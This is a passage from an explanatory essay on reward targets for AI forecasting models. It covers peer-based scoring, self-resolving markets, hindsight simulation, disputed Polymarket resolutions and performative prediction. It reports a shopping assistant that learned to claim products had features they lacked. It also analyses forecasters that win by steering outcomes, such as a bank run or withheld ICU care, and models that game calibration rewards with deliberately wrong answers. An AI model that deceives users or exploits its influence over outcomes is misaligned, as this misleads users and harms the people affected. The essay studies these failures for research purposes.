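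The idea is that a forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and has no reason to suspect a bias should predict that it will reach the answer she believes herself. Karger and colleagues formalise this with a forecaster who cares about the truth with weight *a* and about the prize with weight *b*. Her best report is

(*a* × her estimate of the truth + *b* × her estimate of the others' average) / (*a* + *b*)

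If she expects the other group's estimate to equal her own, she reports what she believes. But suppose she thinks pandemics will kill 500 million people in the next century and expects the others to say 300 million. If she weights the two numbers equally, she reports 400 million, and a bigger prize moves her closer to 300 million. She is therefore scored against the other group's beliefs, and her report depends on what she expects them to be. But the method lets the organiser reward careful work on a question whose outcome won't be known in time.

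Forecasters could also all submit a lazy answer such as zero, and each would match the others perfectly. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster known to work hard is enough to rule this out, provided everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

They tested the method on questions with known answers, so that they could check its accuracy. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and Covid cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to compete for prizes based on actual outcomes, to compete for prizes based on how well they predicted a panel of 17 superforecasters, or to enter a lottery that ignored accuracy. These are the median errors, scaled so that the lottery group's average is zero. Lower is better:

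| Prize based on | Error of the middle forecast | Error over the whole stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters' predictions | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat the lottery and almost matched scoring on outcomes, though it was significantly worse on the second measure. It seems to have motivated people to try, since they spent about as long on the survey as the group scored on outcomes.

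But this was an easy version of the task. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) points out that the participants were predicting the answers of people they knew to be better forecasters, rather than those of a group like their own. They could reasonably treat the superforecasters' predictions as close to the truth. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on outcomes, which no one can offer on a question that never resolves.

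A second study used two groups of experienced forecasters, about a dozen in each. In August 2020 they predicted American Covid deaths with and without various policies, such as a mask mandate or a stay-at-home order. The two groups ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but this agreement doesn't show that either group was right. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

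Private knowledge is a particular problem. Lehmann illustrates it with a simpler game in which two players label a picture and earn a reward if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to match by writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that others could find, but not when the answerer understands a subject better than everyone in the group it has to predict.

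*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range forecasts of threats to humanity. A blind spot shared by the forecasters would be especially hard to detect in such forecasts. Shared blind spots would also be a serious concern if two AI systems trained on similar text had to predict each other's answers.

### Markets that settle themselves

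A forecaster who has seen everyone else's evidence might be a better stand-in for the truth than a separate group. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that relies on such a forecaster. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed probability of closing, and the last forecast replaces the outcome.

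Most participants earn a payment based on how much they improved on the forecast before theirs. If the previous forecast was *q*, the new one is *p* and the final one is *r*, the payment is

*r* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.17 if it ends at 40%. The last few participants receive a flat fee instead, but nobody knows in advance who they will be.

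The obvious way to cheat is to mislead the people who come later. A participant who exaggerates her evidence may pull the final forecast towards her own. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this influence shrinks as more people with independent evidence follow her. Suppose each participant has one private clue that points the right way with probability *a*, and that *k* more people forecast after her. The gap between what she believes and what she expects the final forecast to be is then at most

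¼ × (*a*/(1 − *a*) − (1 − *a*)/*a*) × (2√(*a*(1 − *a*)))^*k*

To keep this gap below one percentage point, the market needs 11 later participants if the clues are right 90% of the time, 45 if they are right 70% of the time, and 149 if they are right 60% of the time. The market therefore needs many later participants for difficult questions, where people's evidence is weak.

The market scores forecasts against the belief of one person, the last participant, who has seen everyone else's forecasts. The advantage is that the market can settle any question at any time and produces a combined forecast as it runs. With enough participants, each person does best by reporting honestly, provided that everyone else does. The proof of this also assumes that participants reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs and have independent evidence. If they have all read the same mistaken article, the last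 participant adopts the mistake and the market rewards the people who repeated it.

Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the design on people and called such tests the most important next step. Lehmann discusses a similar proposal, in which an ordinary market closes at a random time and pays out at its last price. He compares that market to a bubble because the asset has no underlying value. He also describes a market on whether psychology experiments would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. Those prices had predicted 75% of the results correctly, and no participant objected. But the traders had expected real results to determine their payments, so the case doesn't show how people behave when they know their payments depend only on later opinions.

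Evidence from a simpler game is discouraging. In an experiment that Lehmann reviews, people repeatedly earned money according to how their reports compared with other players'. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and were less truthful than people who received a fixed payment. The self-resolving market prevents the easiest kind of coordination, since repeating the previous forecast earns nothing. Participants could still profit if they all swapped the meanings of Yes and No. Strangers who meet once are unlikely to manage this, but AI systems might learn to, since they would play the game thousands of times in training.

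### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Many answers are advice, and their value depends on what happens when someone follows it. A rater who grades advice immediately has to predict those consequences, and the answer itself can make her prediction too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next, and the rater grades the answer only after seeing the simulated result.

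Hindsight training was tested on AI shopping assistants. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see which models had it. After the conversation, the simulated customer chose whether to buy one. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and rated the conversations. For conventional training, it gave its rating before it was told whether the purchase met the customer's needs, and for hindsight training, it gave its rating afterward.

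Liang and colleagues measured the real value of the advice separately. A purchase without the required feature scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest available price for a suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best score was 1. In one set of simulations, the conventionally trained assistant had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the real value of its advice was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Hindsight training lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the real value to 0.18.

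They then had 200 people shop with a conventionally trained assistant or a hindsight-trained one:

| | Conventional training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. Immediate ratings from real people would therefore have shown almost none of the difference between the assistants.

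This target still depends on human judgment, or a model's imitation of it, in two places. The rater judges how good the result is, which is reasonable if the aim is to satisfy the customer, and the simulator predicts what the result will be. But the assistant can't improve its reward by giving the customer false hopes, because the simulator makes its prediction without seeing the conversation. Even a weak simulator helped. When the small assistant model simulated the consequences itself, the real value was 0.12, still far above −0.71.

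However, a simulator's consistent mistakes remain in the training target. If the simulator always predicted that customers would benefit from an extended warranty, the assistant would learn to recommend one. Such mistakes were unlikely in the shopping test because the result depended mainly on whether a product had a listed feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. For advice that depends on whether a bill will pass, the simulator would have to forecast whether it passes, and the assistant would learn to agree with that forecast.

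## A disputed market and who decides what happened

Training on real outcomes avoids these substitutes, but somebody still has to record what happened, which can be difficult. In 2025, bettors on Polymarket, whose questions several of the training runs used, wagered on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He then attended a summit in a black jacket and trousers that most news outlets called a suit, but the people who settle Polymarket's disputes ruled that he had not worn one.

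### The wording and the outfit

Zelensky had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion. When a reporter at the White House asked in February 2025 why he wasn't in a suit, he said he would wear a *kostium* once the war was over. *Market Overview*, part of the community guide Polymarket Guide, notes that the Ukrainian word can also mean a uniform or a matching outfit. Many traders treated the suit market as a bet on peace. In April, a share paying $1 for Yes cost about six cents in an earlier market with a deadline before June.

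The rules of the second market, which the data site Struct reproduces, required an authentic photograph or video of him "wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025", released within the same period. The source for the outcome was "a consensus of credible reporting". The rules did not define a suit, so someone who had seen every photograph from June could still be unsure of the answer, and the question therefore fails the clairvoyant test.

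The dispute centred on photographs of Zelensky at the NATO summit in The Hague on 24 June. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* reports that he wore a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers, and that most outlets covering the event called it a suit. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* quotes the BBC ("black suit") and the New York Post among them. Those who had bet on No answered that the blazer was more stylised than a normal suit jacket and that he wore no tie. They also had a precedent, because the earlier market had settled as No even though he had worn a similar outfit in Berlin in May.

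The written rules favour Yes, because Polymarket's documentation describes the resolution source as the place "where the outcome will be determined from", and most of the press used the word "suit". The argument for No is mainly about consistency. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* quotes a menswear expert, via Wired, who said that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one.

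### How token holders settle a dispute

Polymarket leaves contested outcomes to UMA, a blockchain project whose digital token holders can vote. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the answer stands. An objector has to put down the same amount, which starts a second round of proposals. A second objection sends the question to a vote. The two sides argue online for a day or two, and token holders then vote over about 48 hours.

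They vote in secret, with more tokens giving more votes, and those who end up in the minority pay a penalty. If the majority decides that a proposal came too early, the question goes back for new proposals. The suit market went through three votes, and Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the shares of voting power:

| Date of dispute | No suit yet | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
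| 25 June | 92.74% | 7.26% | not listed |
| 30 June | 93.76% | 6.00% | 0.24% |
| 4 July | 1.30% | 5.44% | 93.25% |

The market settled as No on 8 July. By then traders had bought and sold $242 million of shares, 57% of it in the last six days, according to The Defiant. What Zelensky wore in June was no longer in doubt, so this late trading was about how token holders would vote. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) identifies 2,358 disputed markets and finds that traders kept betting within a day of the dispute in nearly all of them. A developer who used one of these late prices as a training target would teach the model to predict a vote.

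The penalty makes the 93% majority weaker evidence that the outfit wasn't a suit. A token holder who privately thought Yes was right but expected No to win stood to lose money by voting Yes, and the May ruling made it easy to guess how the others would vote. Reciprocal scoring has the same problem, but here the result of the vote also becomes the outcome. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that when the vote is final, the winning answer is correct by definition.

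### Accusations of manipulation

Some losing traders accused large token holders of rigging the result. The ten biggest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, equal to 30% of the tokens used in an average vote. All of UMA's tokens together were worth only $95 million, compared with $242 million of trading in the market, but the trading figure overstates what an attacker could gain. It counts a share again each time it changes hands, while the gain depends on the shares people still hold when the market settles. Liu and colleagues explain that once the truth is clear, shares in the wrong answer cost almost nothing, so someone who controls the vote can buy them and make them pay out in full.

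UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and that a manipulated system would make the voters' own tokens worthless. The Defiant also found no proof of manipulation. Lambur's argument is reasonable for flagrant cheating, but less so for a dispute over the meaning of a vague word, because a ruling that many people find defensible would do little harm to the token's price. Some of the accusers had money at stake too. vukdigital's *When 50+ News Outlets Say Yes, But the Market Says No* (2025) argues for Yes, and Struct's trading record shows a trader of the same name selling 393,396 Yes shares for $394, which would have been worth $393,396 if the ruling had been Yes.

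An earlier vote is harder to defend. In March 2025, people traded about $7 million in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The two countries reached no qualifying agreement, but the vote settled the market as Yes. The allegations have continued, and Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) reports a lawsuit claiming that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation.

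### Invasion, peace and other words

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Oninvest reports that Polymarket had contracts on the question "Will the US invade Venezuela by ...?", with deadlines in January, March and December. Polymarket declined to pay traders who had bet on Yes. About $10.5 million was at stake, according to Boing Boing's *Polymarket refuses to pay $10.5 million in Venezuela "invasion" bets*. One trader quoted by Quartz complained that "words are redefined at will".

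Polymarket's decision here was easier to defend than the voters' decision about the suit. According to wording that Briefly's *War Profiteers Furious After Polymarket Refuses to Pay Out* takes from the New York Times, the rules required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". A raid to seize one man might not have that aim. But intentions are hard to observe, and President Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country. Polymarket explained in an added note that his statement didn't settle the matter.

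A model trained on only the title and the answer No learns that capturing a president isn't an invasion. If it also sees the rules, it can learn the narrower and more defensible lesson that this operation did not meet this condition. However, the final rules include the added note, which was written after the raid, so showing them to the model and asking for a forecast as of December would be leakage. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 such clarifications on Polymarket. In 83% of the cases that could be matched precisely, the clarification came after the question was on the blockchain and before anyone had proposed an answer.

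Other disputes were over a single word or a date. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a market on peace with Iran, with $345 million of bets, was stuck in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". Liu and colleagues mention a market about whether the company Strategy would sell Bitcoin by a deadline. Strategy sold before the deadline but announced the sale afterwards, so the answer depended on whether the question was about the sale or about public knowledge of it.

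### What a model learns from a wrong label

Sometimes the recorded outcome is wrong. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market* reports that a $217,000 market paid out for the Los Angeles Dodgers after the Houston Astros beat them 18–1 at baseball in July 2025. Such errors do limited harm to training if they are rare and random.

Let *q* be the chance that the true answer is Yes. Suppose the resolver records a true Yes as No with probability *a*, and a true No as Yes with probability *b*. A recorded Yes is then either a true Yes that the resolver got right or a true No that the resolver got wrong. The model's score depends on the record, so a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the forecast

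*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b*

If the true chance is 99% and both error rates are 5%, that is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 94.1%. Errors of this kind pull every forecast towards the middle, and they matter most for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible:

| True chance of Yes | Best forecast, 1% errors | Best forecast, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
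| 80% | 79.4% | 77.0% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

With 5% errors, the model learns to give a disaster with a 1% chance a forecast of almost 6%. It still ranks events in the right order, and a developer who knows the error rates can correct its forecasts. If the model's forecast is *r*, the true chance is (*r* − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). For a forecast of 94.1%, this gives 0.891/0.9, or 99%.

The suit ruling is a different kind of error, if it is one at all. Suppose that Zelensky's black outfit is a suit, and that token holders follow their precedent and rule No every time he wears it. For this outfit *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the best forecast is zero no matter how likely he is to wear it. Training on more questions like this makes the problem worse, because the model learns the ruling more firmly. The correction also fails, since 1 − *a* − *b* is zero and the labels contain no information about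 the original question. A developer who measured the resolver's errors over all questions might find a rate of 1% and not notice this problem.

A forecaster scored on these labels does well by studying the resolver. In the final days of the suit market, shares in Yes never rose above 20 cents. The community guide suggests that experienced traders knew the earlier rulings and many of the vocal Yes supporters did not. Traders can also misjudge the resolver. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on American action in Iran with a deadline of 30 April 2026. Most traders thought that a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet would not count, and the price of Yes fell nearly to zero, but those who had bought No lost. By the usual measures of skill, they were bad forecasters, although they were responding to public information about an ambiguous rule.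 According to the paper, no known measure separates predicting an event from predicting how someone will read the criteria, and the distinction may not always be meaningful.

That doubt is fair in the case of the suit. If the word "suit" has no exact boundary, there may be no true answer for the ruling to contradict. But then the model has learned a convention of Polymarket's voters, and it will present that convention as fact to people who have never heard of them. For someone who asks whether Zelensky wore a suit to the summit, a description of his clothes would be more useful than a confident No.

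### How often this happens

Formal disputes are rare. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found them in 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket markets, or 0.31%. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, about 1%, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of UMA proposals are disputed. The figures cover different periods, and some count markets while others count proposals.

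None of these figures is an error rate. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 past UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", which usually means someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed it. Another 25% ended in Yes, 19% in No and 2% in "unknown". Many disputes therefore corrected or prevented a mistake. But an answer that nobody challenged within two hours may still be wrong, and these studies don't measure how often that happens. If the true error rate were around 1%, random errors would move a 99% forecast only to 98%.

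Disputes are more common on questions people care about. Among the markets where Mahrous could observe disputes, the 0.31% that were disputed accounted for 8.6% of trading volume, so the average disputed market had about 28 times the volume of the average market. A developer who chooses heavily traded questions for training will therefore get a larger share of contested labels than usual.

### Better rules, fewer questions or more resolvers

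The pattern of disputes suggests that writing tighter criteria helps to prevent them. Mahrous found a dispute rate of 0.08% for markets that settle from an automatic price feed and 0.15% for those that rely on a sports official. The rate was 1.01% where no source could be identified in the rules, and 1.64% for markets on whether a public figure or outlet would mention a certain word. Among markets of similar subject, date and type of source, the odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules.

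Such figures don't prove cause and effect. For example, markets with at least one rule for special cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, probably because writers add these rules when they expect trouble. Among markets with such rules, those whose rules covered more cases had fewer disputes.

Tighter criteria can also change the question. A rule that a suit is "whatever Reuters calls a suit" would be easy to apply, but the model would learn to predict Reuters's wording. Traders would also have a reason to press Reuters journalists to alter a caption, which would change the record but not the event. A precisely specified source can still be unreliable. Protos describes a market that used a tracking website to settle whether DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, would cancel $3 billion of diversity contracts. Polymarket decided that the website was unreliable and refunded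 the losses.

Discarding doubtful questions takes less work. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of language models that bet on the exchange Kalshi, leaves out markets about who will mention what, and drops a market whose resolution rule is underspecified. It predicts that such cases will disappear as the exchanges mature. New disputes kept arising in 2026, which gives little support to that prediction.

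It also matters when the developer discards bad questions. Throwing out every market that ended in a dispute would remove only about 1% of questions, but it would bias the rest, because whether a dispute arises depends on what happened. Hardly anyone would have argued if Zelensky had worn a T-shirt all month, or a pinstriped suit and tie. Suppose that out of 100 vaguely worded questions, 60 end in a clear No, 20 in a clear Yes and 20 in a borderline event that leads to a dispute. If the developer drops the 20 disputed questions, the model learns that Yes has a 25% chance, and never learns that one question in five has a borderline outcome. Discarding questions based on their wording, before anyone knows the outcome, avoids this bias but catches fewer of the bad ones. The 5% of markets that Mahrous identified as riskiest from the contract text included only 27% of the disputes.

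A third approach is to use several resolvers. If three people each make random mistakes 5% of the time, independently of each other, their majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. This works well for baseball scores, but it can't correct an interpretation that all three share. UMA's voters are also far from independent, because they lose money by disagreeing with the majority. Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong pay a bond for a second, more trusted review, which could take the deposits of voters who had backed a false answer. That might have reversed the mineral-deal vote. They exclude ambiguous markets from their guarantees, because without a single right answer there is no clear basis for punishing anyone.

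For those questions, the resolvers could record their disagreement. Liu and colleagues mention earlier designs that combine several people's reports into a fractional outcome. If six out of ten independent resolvers thought the outfit was a suit, the recorded outcome would be 0.6, and a model that expected this split would do best under the Brier score by answering 60%. The target would then openly depend on judgment, but the model would no longer learn that the answer was certain. UMA's voters already have a 50–50 option for unclear cases, but it received 0.02% of the final vote on the suit.

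## When the answer changes the outcome

People can also change the event itself because someone has forecast it. In a prediction market, people bet on which words the cryptocurrency company Coinbase would use during its earnings call on 30 October 2025. At the end of the call, chief executive Brian Armstrong told investors that he had been "a little distracted" by the market, DL News reports. He then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3", and the bets on those words paid out.

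Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the bets totaled $84,000. Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Integrity Questioned As Coinbase CEO Reads Markets* reports that more than $80,000 of that was on the exchange Kalshi and about $4,000 on Polymarket. Armstrong later wrote "lol this was fun" and described the stunt as spontaneous. Nobody could dispute the outcome, because he did say the words, but he said them because of the bets. FutureWorld's benchmark contains a question of the same type about Google.

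Armstrong reacted to the market's existence, and he would presumably have read out the same list whether the price of "staking" was 20 cents or 80. A forecaster who saw the stunt coming would still have maximized her expected score by reporting her real estimate. Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting stops being the best strategy only when the event depends on the probability she reports.

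Researchers call this *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to philosophy, where a performative utterance is one that does something, such as "I promise". Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein give the example of a trusted AI system that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. They also point to real prediction markets on whether a named person would find a romantic partner. A high price may make that person seem desirable, and a low one may suggest a hidden flaw.

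A forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it is a *fixed point*. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people's reactions could prove them wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used theorems from topology to show that an accurate forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with it. But there may be several fixed points, and a scoring rule may reward a forecaster for choosing a forecast that isn't one of them.

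### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the chance of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system forecasts a probability *p*, the real chance of a run becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The product is zero when *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these are the fixed points. All three forecasts are honest, but the bank is far safer after a forecast of 10% than after one of 90%. These are the expected Brier scores, where lower is better:

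| Forecast | Real chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same score, so the reward does not favour the one that keeps the bank open. Declaring a run certain gets the best score, even though it overstates its probability by 5.4 percentage points and makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would.

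As with any Brier score, the expected score is the forecast's inaccuracy plus the uncertainty of the event:

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*))

A forecaster ordinarily can't change the second part, but the newspaper's system can reduce it by pushing the chance of a run towards 0% or 100%. Raising its forecast from 90% to 100% adds 0.003 for inaccuracy but removes 0.039 for uncertainty.

Under the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes without limit, the best-scoring forecast is about 97%, and that forecast makes the real chance about 94%. The system exaggerates less but still picks a forecast that makes a bank run likely.

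The bank run happens partly because depositors believe the forecast and withdraw their money. The outcome used to train the AI therefore depends partly on what people believe, even though the reward doesn't include anyone's opinion of the forecast and the newspaper can accurately report whether the run took place.

### How far the best forecast is from the truth

The bank run isn't unusual. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast for a randomly drawn smooth reaction is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. This holds for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule.

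A small exaggeration improves the Brier score, where lower is better, because it adds little error and makes the event more predictable. Near the bank's 90% fixed point, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the real chance by about 0.6 points. The forecast is then wrong by about 0.4 points, which adds about 0.00002 to the score when squared, while the greater predictability lowers the score by about 0.005. Exaggerating stops helping only if the forecast has no influence at that point, or if the fixed point is exactly 50%, where a small shift in either direction hardly changes the uncertainty.

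Weak influence leads to smaller errors. Suppose a forecast of 70% would be exactly right, and each extra point in the forecast raises the real chance by 0.2 points:

*f*(*p*) = 0.7 + 0.2(*p* − 0.7)

Forecasting 76.7% then gives the best Brier score, and makes the real chance 71.3%. The expected score is 0.207, compared with 0.210 for the honest forecast. This gain is so small relative to the noise in individual outcomes that training might take a very long time to produce the 76.7% forecast.

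Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper limit on the error. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the real chance by at most *L* points, the best forecast under the Brier score differs from the real chance by at most

*L* × |*p* − 0.5|

With *L* at 0.2, the error can't exceed 10 points. The log score has a lower limit, about 4.5 points for the same influence.

For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes, if the developer knows how strongly the answer could influence the outcome. But such a rule penalizes the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has this imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at probabilities near two-thirds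 and a few cents near one-half. A model trained this way might forecast badly where the penalties are small.

Even then, if there were several fixed points, the rule would favour either the highest or the lowest. A developer could choose a version that favours the bank's 10% over its 90%, but would have to know in advance which outcome was better.

With three or more possible outcomes, such as an election with three candidates, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the answer has only a weak influence on the outcome, the smallest error bound that any such rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

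Simulations suggest these errors could matter. With yes-or-no questions and the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors larger than 5–10 percentage points. They also generated random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. In the 948 cases their program finished, the average error was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives about that error. But the reactions were invented, so the simulations don't show how strongly real readers respond to a forecast.

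When a forecast affects the outcome, every possible forecast can be wrong. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 90% is far too high because it triggers extra care, and a forecast of 20% is far too low because it doesn't. The system gets its best Brier score, 0.13 (lower is better), by forecasting exactly 70%, which doesn't trigger extra care and so leaves these patients with a 90% risk of death. Forecasts above 70% score at least 0.41.

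*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a similar example about Covid. If policymakers order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always works, no published probability can be correct.

A forecaster can get around this by randomising. In the Covid example, it could publish 49.9% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The lower number would always lead to many infections and the higher one to few. Someone who rounded the forecasts to the nearest percent would find that infections surged after half of the 50% forecasts, as calibration requires. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always achieve this kind of calibration, however abruptly people react, and can learn to do so efficiently by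 watching outcomes. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless, explaining none of the variation in outcomes and having a squared error at least as large as any alternative's. A good calibration score is therefore even weaker evidence of skill when forecasts affect events.

### Whether training would reward influence

These results describe the forecasts that would score best, but training doesn't necessarily produce them. Most outcome-based training runs have used questions that had already resolved. A forecast made in 2026 can't change an election held in 2024, so a model gets no reward for trying to influence the result.

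Training on past questions does not determine how the model will behave once people read its forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein point out that it might have learned to predict what will happen after its forecast, or what would happen without one. Both kinds of prediction earn the same reward during training, because the forecasts do not affect the outcomes. They start to differ only when the newspaper publishes the first forecast about the bank.

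A developer who trains on live questions could publish a forecast, observe how often the event happens and fit the next forecast to that frequency. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% makes the real chance 47.6%. If the next forecast is 47.6%, the real chance falls to 44.6%, and the forecasts keep falling until they settle at 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, the forecasts rise to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and eventually settle at 90%.

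This kind of retraining settles on an honest forecast if people's reactions are not too abrupt. It also gives the model no incentive to favor the bank run, which is why Oesterheld and colleagues consider it safer. But the bank's survival still depends on whether the first forecast was above or below 60%. In the intensive care example, retraining never settles, because the forecast keeps crossing the 70% threshold. A prediction market behaves somewhat like retraining. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the market price ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has only a small effect on it.

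Retraining treats each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. Reinforcement learning tries several forecasts and makes those that score well more likely, whatever the reason. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs, can therefore reward forecasts for influencing the outcome.

GRPO, as developers usually apply it, should weaken this effect. FutureWorld, for example, makes four attempts at each question and scores them all against the same outcome. Suppose it published one forecast of 92% for a bank run, while its other three attempts gave 90%. If publication helped to cause the run, all four forecasts would score well, and subtracting the group's average would remove most of the gain. A method that made one forecast per question and compared scores across questions would keep the gain, and could teach the model that alarming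 forecasts about banks score well.

Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to exploit its influence even if the developer never trains it to do so:

- The model may search for the forecast with the highest expected score. A model that reasons about how readers will respond could discover the advantage of forecasting 100% by itself.
- Developers or customers may select models by their results. A newspaper that tried two systems and kept the one with the better Brier score would drop a system that forecast 10% and keep one that forecast 100%.
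- A model trained only on past events may generalise badly when its forecasts begin to affect events.
- Developers may build powerful models by some method other than gradual updates to their parameters.

Selection by results needs the fewest assumptions about a model's internal reasoning. Companies already compare forecasting systems by their live scores, and a system would not need to represent the reason for its high score in order to win. But selection can favour systems that influence outcomes only if people act on the forecasts and the effect on scores is large enough to stand out from differences in ordinary forecasting skill.

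Hudson also tested the effects of the incentive in a small simulation, where a neural network predicted the results of eight possible actions and a simulated user relied on those predictions to choose one. Hudson let the training method account for how each prediction affected the user's choice. The network became very accurate about the actions the user chose, because it steered the user towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Hudson's proposed remedy, in which forecasters compete for a fixed total score, avoided this. The experiment shows that the incentive can do harm, but not that ordinary training creates it, since Hudson built it in.

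### Language models that control what they predict

Recent experiments with language models have mostly studied a simpler case, in which a model predicts its own behaviour. Suppose a model answers a question and gives the probability that its answer is correct. If the model is rewarded only for its Brier score, it can get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0%, because it has complete control over the event it is predicting, much as Armstrong did.

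In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that adding one point for a correct answer removes this worry. OpenForecaster's developers tried the resulting reward, among others. Under it, a model that honestly reports its chance *c* of being right earns *c*² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The extra point is not enough with the log score, which penalizes uncertainty more. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. Being wrong on purpose has a higher expected reward unless the model has an answer with at least about a 65% chance of being correct.

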